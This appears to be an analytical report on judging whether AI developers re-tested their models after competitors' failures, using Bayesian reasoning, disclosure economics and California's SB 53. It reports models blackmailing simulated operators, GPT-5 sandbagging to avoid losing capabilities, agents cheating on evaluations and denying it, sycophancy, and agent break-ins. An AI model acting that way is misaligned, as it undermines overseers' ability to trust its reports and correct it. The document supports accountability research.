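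Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that the Claude models were more cautious than several of OpenAI's about helping with abuse, but were regularly sycophantic and sometimes confirmed users' delusions. The four areas OpenAI tested did not include sycophancy, so this finding presumably comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. If so, Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy, the fault behind the April rollback, without OpenAI doing the same for Claude.

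OpenAI replied that it was already working hard on sycophancy. It said that GPT-5, released in early August, was substantially less sycophantic, and that it had published its first sycophancy evaluations with that model. The joint exercise had tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, so the results covered an older generation of models by the time they came out.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* notes that the exercise followed users' complaints about sycophancy in ChatGPT. The timing alone doesn't show that those complaints prompted the exercise, and OpenAI described a more general goal of finding gaps that a developer might otherwise miss.

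The exercise tested again for blackmail. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan*, every model from both companies at least sometimes tried to blackmail its simulated operator when it had a clear opportunity and a strong incentive.

OpenAI warned against treating the results as a ranking, and one of its tests shows why. OpenAI gave Claude prompts that human testers had found by attacking particular OpenAI models. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did very well and beat o3, which OpenAI said it expected because the prompts targeted its own models' weaknesses. A test that a developer builds around its own model's failure can easily make competitors' models look better than they are.

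A developer also needs access to a competitor's models to test them. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools that same month over an alleged breach of its terms of service.

### Did the other developers run the scenarios themselves?

OpenAI has come closest to saying so. It wrote that its reasoning models, such as o3, had performed well across Anthropic's tests, and that it "had found similar results internally". OpenAI had evidently tested its models for some of the same kinds of behaviour, but it didn't mention the blackmail scenarios in that remark or give a date for the internal work.

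It also said that it tracks self-preservation through its own evaluations and outside testers such as Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 sometimes deliberately underperformed in a test to avoid having capabilities removed. That situation resembles a threat of replacement, but Apollo's test is different from Anthropic's.

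OpenAI's record on blackmail is thin on all four questions. A trigger is *not shown*. What it checked and what it found are both *suggested*, because "similar results" may not refer to blackmail tests. Outside confirmation is *not shown*. Anthropic's tests support OpenAI's view that o3 is fairly robust, but they can't confirm what OpenAI did internally.

The public tests don't settle any of the four questions for Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, because an outsider's test doesn't show what the developer did. Any of these companies could have run Anthropic's code and reported the result in a later system card or paper, so the label "nothing found" doesn't apply to them without a full search of their publications.

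### What later models did in the same scenarios

The best clue outsiders have to whether a developer acted is a change in behaviour between two versions of its model. *From 8B to Frontier*, a post on the LessWrong forum, describes how outside researchers tested 22 models from nine developers using a version of Anthropic's code. They did 100 runs for each combination of model, scenario and instructions that they tried. The table compares some of the blackmail rates.

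| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4: 96% (Anthropic's own figure) | Opus 4.7: 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 91% | GPT-5.5: 0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 99% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 95% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek Chat: 72% | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 99% |

Zero in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, since a model with that rate would still complete 100 runs without blackmail about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰). Even so, the drops for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are very large. The post concludes that both companies appear to have fixed the problem. Its figures show that the newer models behave better in these scenarios, but a deliberate fix is only one possible reason.

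Some of the improvement could have come from new training data. Anthropic's scenarios had been public since June 2025, along with much commentary treating blackmail as the wrong response. A later model could have learned from this material without its developer deciding to fix the fault. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Google and DeepSeek could have trained on the same material, yet their later models still blackmailed in almost every run.

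The newer models may also have recognised the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also scored 0%, identified the blackmail scenario as a test in all 100 runs. One commenter suggested that this awareness might explain the low rates, and noted that it is hard to check for awareness in OpenAI's models because outside users can't see their reasoning. The researchers thought it more likely that the models had learned to reason correctly about self-preservation. Claude's replies can't show which explanation is right, because it both identified the test and explained why blackmail would be wrong. Anthropic's imitations of the 2026 break-ins showed that recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour.

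General improvement is a particularly good explanation for OpenAI's low blackmail rates. Its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini already had low rates in Anthropic's original study. Both were released before Anthropic published the study, so OpenAI can't have trained them in response. The news story about the study suggested that the cause might be a training method that teaches OpenAI's reasoning models to consider the company's safety rules before answering. If later GPT-5 models inherited that method, their rates would have been low even if OpenAI had ignored Anthropic's findings. GPT-5.5's rate differs little from o3's, so its improvement over GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering, is weak evidence that OpenAI fixed something after June 2025.

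A private fix is a more likely explanation if the improvement is specific to the fault. The difference-in-differences method from the comparison of system cards also applies here. If blackmail falls sharply while equally serious behaviour stays the same, general improvement is a poor explanation. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 had rates close to zero in all three of Anthropic's scenarios, which is consistent with general improvement but also with a fix aimed at all the published scenarios.

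DeepSeek V4 Pro's results are more uneven. An explicit safety instruction cut its rate of leaking from 54% to 12% and its rate of letting the executive die from 91% to between 10% and 13%, but its blackmail rate fell only from 99% to 64%. The researchers take this as a sign that DeepSeek's safety training had concentrated on the more severe harms. They acknowledge that the scenarios use different emails, characters and tools, which may explain some of the difference.

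Two other patterns would strengthen the case that the developer made a fix. One is an improvement that persists when the tester rewrites the scenario so that the model is unlikely to recognise it. The other is an improvement that appears in a small update to an existing model soon after the competitor's failure. The same timing is weak evidence when the improvement appears in a new generation of models, because so much else has changed.

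When behaviour doesn't improve, we can conclude less, but with more confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 95% is strong evidence that Google had not fixed this fault in that model, but it doesn't show why. Google may never have looked for the fault, may have looked and decided that such an artificial scenario didn't matter, or may have tried a fix that failed. If a developer privately checks a model that never had the fault, the model's behaviour has no reason to change, so no one's tests will show that the check took place.

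### Gray Swan's tracker of cheating agents

A published scenario gets less useful as models learn to recognise it. The AI security company Gray Swan avoids much of this problem in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, by keeping the test items private. The company writes the tests, runs new models on them and publishes the scores.

One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking by AI agents. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). An agent cheats if, for example, it tampers with the scoring or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

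| Model or group | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small gaps in this table could be due to chance. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to that of GPT-6.2 Astra or the best Gemini 4 model. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

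The scores show which models cheat, but not which developers had checked for cheating. xAI might have measured the same tendency in Grok 4.7 and released it anyway, as it released Grok 4.1 despite a worse sycophancy score. The fall from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5 is consistent with a deliberate fix, and Anthropic had good reason to make one after its own incidents that summer. But it's impossible to tell from the tracker whether those incidents led to the drop, or whether it was a response to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face or ordinary progress in training.

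Outsiders can't inspect private test items or repeat the test, so readers have to trust Gray Swan. It pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. A developer that bought one after a competitor's model failed would be re-testing its own model, and the public might never hear of it.

Other testers have also found that cheating is widespread. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in AISI's hacking tests cheated and that most did not admit it when asked. When a competitor's model is caught cheating, it is therefore sensible to assume that other models cheat too, and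 useful to ask how often.

Public tests can largely replace a private re-test when the fault shows up in a released model's behaviour and a test for it already exists. They can't replace one for every fault in the earlier cases. The models that broke into Hugging Face included an unreleased prototype, which outsiders could not have tested. The training error of spring 2026 might not show in a model's behaviour, so finding it required access to the training records.

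### What to keep for a fair comparison

To compare a model before and after a competitor's failure, a researcher needs to know the exact version of each model and the date of every run, because a developer can update a model without changing the name that customers see. It is best to run the old and new versions side by side while both are available, since a developer may withdraw the old one.

The tester has to keep the prompts identical between rounds, even in details that seem harmless. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% with the ordinary prompt to 8.5% with the strictest one, although stricter wording sometimes increased it for four models. If a researcher had used the ordinary prompt in June and the strictest one in September, it would have looked as if developers had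 fixed the problem.

*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) reports an even larger effect in a chess test. OpenAI's Astra model used a chess program in all 20 attempts when the prompt described the test as one of the model's own ability at chess. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability", the model used the program in none of five attempts. Hoang argues that the original wording was ambiguous, which would make some of the apparent cheating a misunderstanding.

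Researchers should also keep the full transcripts and a record of how they graded them. In one of OpenAI's tests of Claude, errors by the automated grader made Claude look worse than o3 when the two performed about equally. With the transcripts, researchers can regrade the old and new runs by the same method. It also helps to keep a few variants of each scenario unpublished, to test later models that may have learned to recognise the published ones.

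## How to reason from silence

Across the five cases, the public record answers the four questions as follows.

| Case | Developer | Trigger stated? | What did it check? | What did it find? | Confirmed outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, 2026 | Anthropic | Shown | Shown | Shown | Not shown |
| Break-ins during Irregular's tests, 2026 | Meta, Google | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
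| Graders reading the chain of thought, 2026 | OpenAI | Not shown | Shown | Shown | Not shown |
| Sycophancy, 2025 | Anthropic, xAI | Not shown | Shown, for new models | Shown, for new models | Not shown |
| Sycophancy, 2025 | Google, Meta | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Blackmail scenarios, 2025 | OpenAI | Not shown | Suggested | Suggested | Not shown |

The other developers whose models went through Anthropic's blackmail scenarios have no row, because grading them would take a full search of their publications.

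Anthropic is the only developer that named a competitor's failure as its reason for a check, and no outside organisation has publicly confirmed any of these checks. A grade of "not shown" describes only the public record, but most readers want to know how likely it is that the company checked. To work that out from the record, a researcher has to estimate how often companies that do check keep quiet about it.

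### How far silence should lower a belief

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a belief given new evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds. A 60% chance that a developer checked its models means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The revised odds are the original odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

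Here the claim is that the developer checked, and the evidence is its silence. A developer that did not check has no check to report, so unless it lies, it is certain to be silent. The bottom of the ratio is therefore 1, and the likelihood ratio is simply the chance that a developer that did check would stay silent. If we call that chance *s*, the rule is:

odds after silence = odds before silence × *s*

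If seven in ten checks go unpublished, the odds fall from 1.5 to 1.05 (1.5 × 0.7), a chance of about 51%. If only one in ten goes unpublished, the odds fall to 0.15 and the chance to 13%. The table gives results for some other starting points.

| Chance that it checked, before silence | *s* = 0.9 | *s* = 0.7 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28% | 23% | 18% | 4% |
| 60% | 57% | 51% | 43% | 13% |
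| 90% | 89% | 86% | 82% | 47% |

All of these inputs are illustrative, because no one appears to have measured how often AI developers publish such checks.

Two researchers can agree about everything in the record, start from the same 60%, and still end up at 51% and 13% because they disagree about the company's publishing habits. They should therefore look for more evidence about those habits. A high value of *s* is reasonable for xAI, which discloses very little. Anthropic published its own break-ins within nine days of OpenAI's disclosure, which is a reason to use a lower value for it, at least for serious findings.

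Silence can't make it more likely that a developer checked, because *s* can't be greater than 1. Someone who argues that a company "must be looking into it, because it has gone so quiet" is relying on other evidence or making a mistake.

Researchers can also mistakenly count the same silence several times. If a researcher finds nothing in a company's system card, changelog or blog, and multiplies the odds that the company checked by 0.7 for each, the probability falls from 60% to 34%. But if one manager decided not to publish the check, all three records would omit it for the same reason, so the researcher should multiply only once, which gives 51%. An extra record should lower the estimate only if the check could have appeared there despite being absent from the others.

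Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that some arguments from missing evidence are legitimate, though logic textbooks often treat them as a fallacy. They consider the textbook examples weak rather than unsound. The argument in the 60% row is also weak, because with *s* at 0.9, silence lowers the estimate by less than three percentage points.

### Separating clean results from faults

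A developer that checks its model may find the fault or get a clean result, and it is unlikely to be equally quiet about both. The calculation therefore uses three states: no check, a check that finds the fault, and a check that comes back clean. The probability of each state given silence is its starting probability times the chance of silence in that state, divided by the sum of all three products, which is 0.86 here.

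| State | Before silence | Chance of silence | Product | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not check | 40% | 1 | 0.40 | 47% |
| Checked, clean result | 40% | 0.9 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Checked, found the fault | 20% | 0.5 | 0.10 | 12% |

These inputs are also illustrative. They are based on the assumption that people rarely have a reason to write about a clean result, while a fault often becomes public through a fix, a victim or a leak. If so, silence lowers the chance that the developer checked only slightly, from 60% to about 53%, but it lowers the chance that the developer found the fault proportionally more, from 20% to 12%.

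A company might instead advertise its clean results and hide its faults. If we swap the two chances of silence, so that clean results stay private half the time and faults nine times in ten, the three figures become 51%, 26% and 23%. Silence now makes it slightly more likely that the company found a fault. A researcher therefore can't say whether silence is reassuring without deciding which kind of result the company would rather keep private.

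A developer that never checked for the fault could be selling a faulty model without knowing it, so the chance that a model has the fault also differs from the chance that its developer found it. If faults are as common in unchecked models as in checked ones, the inputs in the table imply that the chance of a fault is one in three before accounting for the developer's silence and about 27% after.

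### Elapsed time and direct questions

The day after a competitor's model fails, every developer is silent, including those that have already started testing. At that point *s* is close to 1, so silence is almost no evidence that a developer hasn't re-tested. It becomes stronger evidence only as time passes without the publication we would expect from a developer that had re-tested.

If a developer eventually publishes nine in ten of its checks, but six in ten are still unpublished after a month, a month of silence lowers the estimated probability that it ran a check from 60% to 47%. If every check it will ever publish is out within six months, six months of silence lowers the estimate to 13%, and further silence doesn't change it. For a developer that publishes very little, the estimate levels off much sooner and at a much higher value.

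Reporting delays vary a lot. Anthropic reported its log search nine days after OpenAI's disclosure but did not report its simulated attack on Hugging Face until September. A researcher would have been wrong to treat two weeks of silence about a re-test as meaningful. Whether the next system card or risk report mentions a re-test matters more than how many days have passed, particularly if the company normally reports such tests there.

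A company may also withhold one finding because it expects another. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) model firms that receive several pieces of news over time. A manager deciding whether to release one piece has to consider that a second may arrive and be worth releasing too. Anthropic may have been in a similar position on August 31, when it had not yet disclosed its fourth incident.

A developer's response to a journalist's question can change the estimate in a day. Suppose a reporter asks the developer in the three-state table whether it tested its current model, and it declines to answer. Assume that a developer with a clean result would decline 40% of the time, and one that found the fault or never checked would decline 90% of the time. The refusal changes the figures left after the first silence as follows.

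| State | After silence | After declining to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did not check | 47% | 61% |
| Checked, clean result | 42% | 24% |
| Checked, found the fault | 12% | 15% |

A refusal to comment mainly lowers the probability that the company re-tested its model and got a clean result, because a company with good news has an easy answer to give. But a refusal is evidence only if the company's reply depends on whether it re-tested and what it found. Some companies never comment on testing, so a refusal from one of them is not evidence either way. When Gizmodo asked xAI about Grok 4.1, it got an automatic reply, with no sign that anyone at xAI had considered the question.

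An evasive reply is also more informative when the question is specific. A company can answer "Do you test for this?" with a sentence about rigorous testing that would be equally true whatever it had done. It is harder to answer "Did you test the model your customers are using now, after July 21, and what did you run?" that way. If the company does give a specific answer, a later leak or audit could prove it false.

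### The historian's conditions

In what historians call an argument from silence, someone infers that an event probably didn't happen because a source doesn't mention it. *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (Duncan, 2012) begins with the best-known example, the Sherlock Holmes story in which a guard dog does nothing during the night. Holmes infers that the dog knew the visitor. This is a good inference because dogs reliably bark at strangers.

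Human authors are less reliable. The philosopher Timothy McGrew proposed three questions for judging whether a source's silence means anything. *Religion and Arguments from Silence* (Milstead, 2018) sets them out with worked numbers. If the event had happened, how likely is the author to have noticed it? If the author had noticed it, how likely are they to have recorded it? If they had recorded it, how likely is the record to have survived and be known to historians? Multiplying the three probabilities gives an estimate of how likely we would be to have the evidence if the event were real.

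The product shrinks quickly. If the chance that the event never happened starts at 50%, silence raises it to 79% when each of the three answers is 90%, but only to 59% when each is 67%.

A researcher can use the same questions to estimate *s* for an AI developer. The first needs some adjustment, because a company will almost always know about its own test, but the people who write its system cards may not. An engineer may spend an afternoon checking a model, see nothing wrong and tell only a few colleagues. The first question is then whether anyone who could publish the check hears about it. The second is whether they publish it, and the third is whether a researcher can still find the record. Staff delete posts, and developers sometimes replace documents without saying so, as Zhu found.

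Suppose the answers are 80%, 50% and 75%. Then 30% of checks come to light (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75), so *s* is 0.7 and silence lowers a 60% estimate only to 51%. For *s* to be 0.1, all three answers would have to be about 97%. Few companies' records are that complete, so an argument from silence about an AI developer will usually be weak.

An argument from silence gets weaker when a researcher relies on someone else's account of the records. Milstead's main example is a nineteenth-century argument about Papias, a second-century bishop whose writings are mostly lost. The critic Walter Cassels argued that Papias didn't know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the later historian Eusebius never mentions Papias referring to them. His opponent J. B. Lightfoot pointed out that this depends on two silences, one inside the other. Papias had to notice the Gospels and mention them in writing that survived,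 and then Eusebius had to notice that mention and record it in writing that also survived. With six steps at 60% each instead of three, silence raises a 50% estimate that something didn't happen to only about 51%.

News stories about Irregular's tests don't mention a check by Mistral, but concluding from this that Mistral made none would repeat Cassels's mistake. The stories would mention a check only if Mistral had published it and a reporter had noticed it and thought it worth including.

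The philosopher John Lange objected in 1966 that historians usually can't measure these probabilities, because the event may be the only one of its kind. He concluded that they have to rely on hunches. Milstead answers this by using a range, from the strongest values anyone could reasonably grant to the weakest. This is good practice when studying AI developers. If the conclusion holds at both *s* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.9, it doesn't depend on the hunch. Otherwise, the researcher should publish the range.

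### When silence should count as bad news

In one economic theory, silence is much stronger evidence than this. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates it with a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller can say as little as they like but can't lie, because anyone can count the apples afterwards.

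Suppose a seller says nothing about how many apples are in a box. If the box held three, the seller could have said "at least three" and got a better price, so buyers conclude that it is empty. Buyers likewise take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. They always assume the worst consistent with what the seller has told them, so the seller does best by telling them everything.

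Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer assumes that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable information. Milgrom calls this "extreme skepticism", and the salesman responds to it by disclosing everything.

Applied to AI, this would mean that a developer that says nothing after a competitor's failure has found a severe case of the same fault in its own model. The argument fails for most of the cases in the table because outsiders don't know whether the developer tested its model, so it may have no result to withhold. Outsiders also can't verify many of the statements that developers do make. "We take safety seriously" has the same defect as Grossman's example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in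 the world.

The conditions are closer to being met once a company has published results from a test. It has been public knowledge since August 2025 that xAI measures sycophancy. If xAI had left the scores out of its November model card, readers could reasonably have suspected that they were bad. It published them even though they had got worse. It isn't clear whether xAI did so to avoid that suspicion, but when a company reports a test regularly, a later omission is much more informative than silence about a test it has never mentioned.

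Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information whose release wouldn't harm the business. One answer, which Jung and Kwon (1988) developed in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has learned nothing or has learned something bad. The result is partial disclosure, in which managers release good news and withhold bad news.

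Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, gives the formula. Let *p* be the chance that a seller has information, and *G* the chance that the information is bad enough for the seller to withhold it. If the seller says nothing, the chance that they had no information is:

(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* + *pG*)

With *p* at 60% and *G* at 30%, this comes to 69%. The formula is the rule for silence from earlier in this section, with *G* in place of *s*. The economic theory also explains where *s* comes from. A seller with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news, which is easier when many sellers have no news. If everyone knows that most developers never check, a developer that has found a fault has little to fear from saying nothing.

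In Dye's model, a fact finder such as a reporter or auditor investigates every silent seller and catches some of those who withheld information. A seller's silence is more reassuring when the investigation finds nothing. If the fact finder catches half of those who withheld information, the chance that a silent seller who wasn't caught had none rises from 69% to 82%. Journalists played this part for Meta and Google in 2026, but they don't investigate every developer.

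Another of Dye's papers, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, considers investors who may find out whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to know this, the worse the news has to be before the firm withholds it. A reporter who can ask only one question should therefore ask whether the company ran the test, because the company will find it harder to withhold a result once the public knows it exists.

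Jung and Kwon also describe how withholding can come to light. Investors learn some bad news from another source, and the manager then releases information showing that things aren't as bad as investors feared, which reveals that the manager had the information all along. Google did much the same when it responded to The Wall Street Journal's story by explaining that Gemini had stopped by itself.

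These models predict that companies will publish clean results and hide faults, whereas the three-state table assumed the opposite. Which is right probably depends on how well known the fault is. After a famous failure, a clean result is worth advertising, as METR's early report of its own scan and Anthropic's clean simulation suggest. If the fault is obscure, such as a grader that can read an AI model's reasoning, few customers would care about a clean result, and the developer might mention it only in an internal message. These models also treat whether a seller has information as fixed, but a developer can choose not to test, and disclosure rules could affect that choice.

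### How people read silence in practice

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the theory in an experiment, using a simple game between a sender who has private information and a receiver who has to act without it. They also asked both players what they believed, to tell whether a mistake came from a wrong belief or from failing to act on a correct one.

In a small example of the theory, a sender sees a number from one to five, each equally likely, and can either show it or leave the message blank. The receiver guesses the number and earns more for a closer guess, while the sender earns more for a higher one. If the receiver ignored the sender's motives, they would guess three, the average, whenever the message was blank. A sender with a one or a two would then gain by hiding it. But if only ones and twos are hidden, the best guess for a blank message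 is 1.5. A sender with a two then does better to show it, so a blank message can only mean a one.

In the experiment, this process stopped partway. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld. Their stated beliefs were too generous, as were their actions, so they had misjudged what silence meant. Senders took advantage of this. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and on average their expectations were accurate.

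The researchers found this lack of scepticism when people didn't get repeated feedback, and people who follow AI companies normally don't get it either. Except in rare cases such as Google's, readers don't find out what a company's silence concealed, so they get few chances to correct themselves.

In the experiment, the receiver knows that the sender has the information. Outsiders rarely know that about an AI developer, so the experiment doesn't show that readers should always be more suspicious. Treating every silent developer as guilty would be the error that Dye and Jung and Kwon identified. The experiment is a better guide when a check certainly took place and the company hasn't released the result. Meta's promised retrospective on its 2026 incident is close to such a case, so readers should become more sceptical the longer it takes.

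### Why the known cases can't supply the rate of silence

Counting known checks can't replace the illustrative values of *s* with an estimate, because *s* is the share of checks that stay private and a list of known checks contains none of those. Suppose researchers know of nine checks. If one check in ten stays private, there were ten in total and one is missing from the list. If nine in ten stay private, there were 90 and 81 are missing. Researchers would have the same list in both cases, and finding a tenth check wouldn't help them distinguish the two.

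The known cases are also unusual. Anthropic accounts for much of what is public about how developers respond to a competitor's failure, and it publishes more of this kind of material than most of its competitors. The faults were serious or embarrassing enough for journalists to follow. A researcher who took the Hugging Face case as typical would expect developers to start searching within two days and publish within nine, and would then treat a month of silence as strong evidence that a company had done nothing.

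The Google case proves that a developer can know about an incident, deal with it and say nothing, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because the case is known only through a newspaper report.

To measure *s*, researchers need a list of checks compiled without regard to whether the company published them. Zhu could calculate how often developers left out changes to their safety frameworks because both versions of each document were available to compare, which revealed the changes independently. No such list exists for re-tests.

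Irregular's search of its logs is the closest thing to a full count in these cases, though it covers incidents rather than checks. The contractor apparently notified three developers, and only OpenAI published before a journalist did. One in three is a poor estimate of how often developers disclose incidents on their own, because Meta might have published later without the leak, and a fourth or fifth client may not have disclosed anything yet.

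People who see a developer's internal records, whether or not it publishes them, could provide better estimates. METR's staff inside Anthropic have this access, as do OpenAI's embedded assessors within the limits of their agreements. Even a count of checks would help, and assessors could give one without revealing what the checks found. For example, if a company ran 12 checks after competitors' failures in a year and published three, *s* for that company and year would be 0.75.

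### Wording that a researcher can defend

Until such counts exist, researchers should report only what the record contains. The table gives wording for each strength of evidence, from strongest to weakest. The last three rows cover different kinds of silence, which are easy to confuse.

| Evidence | Wording that the evidence supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| The developer describes the check and its trigger, and an outsider with access has confirmed both | "After A's failure, B tested its model and found X, which C has confirmed." | "B's model is free of the fault." |
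| The same, without outside confirmation | "Anthropic reported that it searched its test records because of OpenAI's disclosure and found four incidents." | "Anthropic had only four incidents." |
| The developer describes a check but gives no trigger | "OpenAI reported that it scanned earlier training runs. It has not said whether Anthropic's disclosure played a part." | "OpenAI checked after Anthropic's disclosure." |
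| The record fits a response and other explanations equally well | "Anthropic's May 2025 card includes tests with delusional users, which may or may not be a response to OpenAI's rollback." | "Anthropic added the tests in response to the rollback." |
| The developer confirmed an incident and described no wider search | "Google confirmed three incidents. It has not publicly described a search for others." | "Google did not look for others." |
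| The developer declined to answer | "Asked on this date whether it had tested this model, B declined to comment." | "B refused to deny that its model has the fault." |
| A full search found nothing | "A search of B's announcements, system cards, release notes and staff statements up to this date found no record of a check." | "B did not check." |
| Nobody has searched or asked | "It is not known whether B checked." | "B has been silent." |

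The third row's faulty wording is literally true if "after" refers only to publication dates, but nearly every reader will take it to mean "because of". "Following" and "in the wake of" have the same problem. To give only the order of events, a writer can state the two dates and add that the company hasn't explained any connection.

Writing that a company "failed to test" for a problem or "ignored" it requires evidence that the company made no check, such as its own statement, and silence isn't enough. For example, OpenAI admitted in May 2025 that none of its pre-release tests had tracked sycophancy, which would justify writing that the company had not tested for it.

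A researcher who gives a probability should publish the inputs with it. For example, they could write, "We thought there was a 60% chance that B had checked. We assume that between 50% and 90% of such checks stay private, so after six months of silence we put the chance at between 43% and 57%." A reader who thinks B publishes more of its checks can then change that assumption and recalculate.

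## What laws and regulators can already require

A developer that has published nothing about a re-test may still have told a government about it. California has required large AI developers to report certain incidents and risk assessments since January 2026, and the European Union has broader rules. A similar New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois has also enacted one. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank AEI, compares the three states' laws.

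These laws mainly require a developer to report serious incidents involving its own models. A duty to report checks prompted by another developer's incident would differ because it would apply even when a check found no serious incident. For example, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no new incident of similar severity, so a duty to report incidents would not have required it to disclose the scan.

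An incident-reporting duty would also let a regulator that receives no report conclude that a developer isn't hiding a fault, but the regulator would have little idea whether the developer had looked for one. The developer in the three-state table has a 40% chance of having made no check, a 40% chance of having got a clean result and a 20% chance of having found the fault. Assume again that nine in ten clean results stay private. If the law makes every developer that finds the fault report it, a developer that has reported and published nothing has a 53% chance of never having checked and a 47% chance of having checked and got a clean result (0.40 and 0.36 as shares of 0.76).

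### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law addresses *catastrophic risk*, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a largely unsupervised model, or a model evading human control.

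When a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report. A large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. A system card can serve as this report, so the law, like system cards, doesn't cover re-tests of models already in use or the reasons for running a test.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" involving their own models to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. An incident qualifies if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also qualifies, even without such harm, if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

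Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face fell outside this duty. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local, which published the story, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators, who had agreed not to examine whether the company acted appropriately on what it knew. If OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in, a competitor that checked for the same problem and found nothing certainly had no duty to report its results.

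The law's most relevant duty, and its least visible, is that a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Suppose that after the Hugging Face break-in, a competitor tested whether its internal agents could break out and attack other companies. If the test was part of a catastrophic risk assessment, its result could appear in the next summary, even if it found no problem. But the developer could leave out what prompted the test, and a test for a lesser harm would not belong in the summary.

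Outsiders can't read these summaries. Developers submit the summaries and their incident reports confidentially, through the portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act Reporting*, and California's public records law exempts both. The state can pass incident reports to the Legislature and the governor, but these copies may be redacted to hide what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). From January 2027, Cal OES must also produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, but the law doesn't require it to cover the internal-use summaries.

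SB 53 makes some public statements more credible because it bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. A large developer that violates this ban faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, although only the state's attorney general can sue. For example, a large developer could face this penalty if it falsely announced that it had repeated a competitor's break-in scenario on its current model and seen no attacks.

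This is a modest improvement. A million-dollar penalty is small for a company with billions in revenue, and the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It also doesn't penalise companies for saying nothing. Sycophancy would normally fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk, so a false claim to have tested for it could be penalised only under some other law.

Employees who assess these risks can report a serious danger or a violation of the law, and SB 53 protects them from retaliation. A private check that finds no problem is neither a danger nor a violation, so these reports are unlikely to reveal that it took place.

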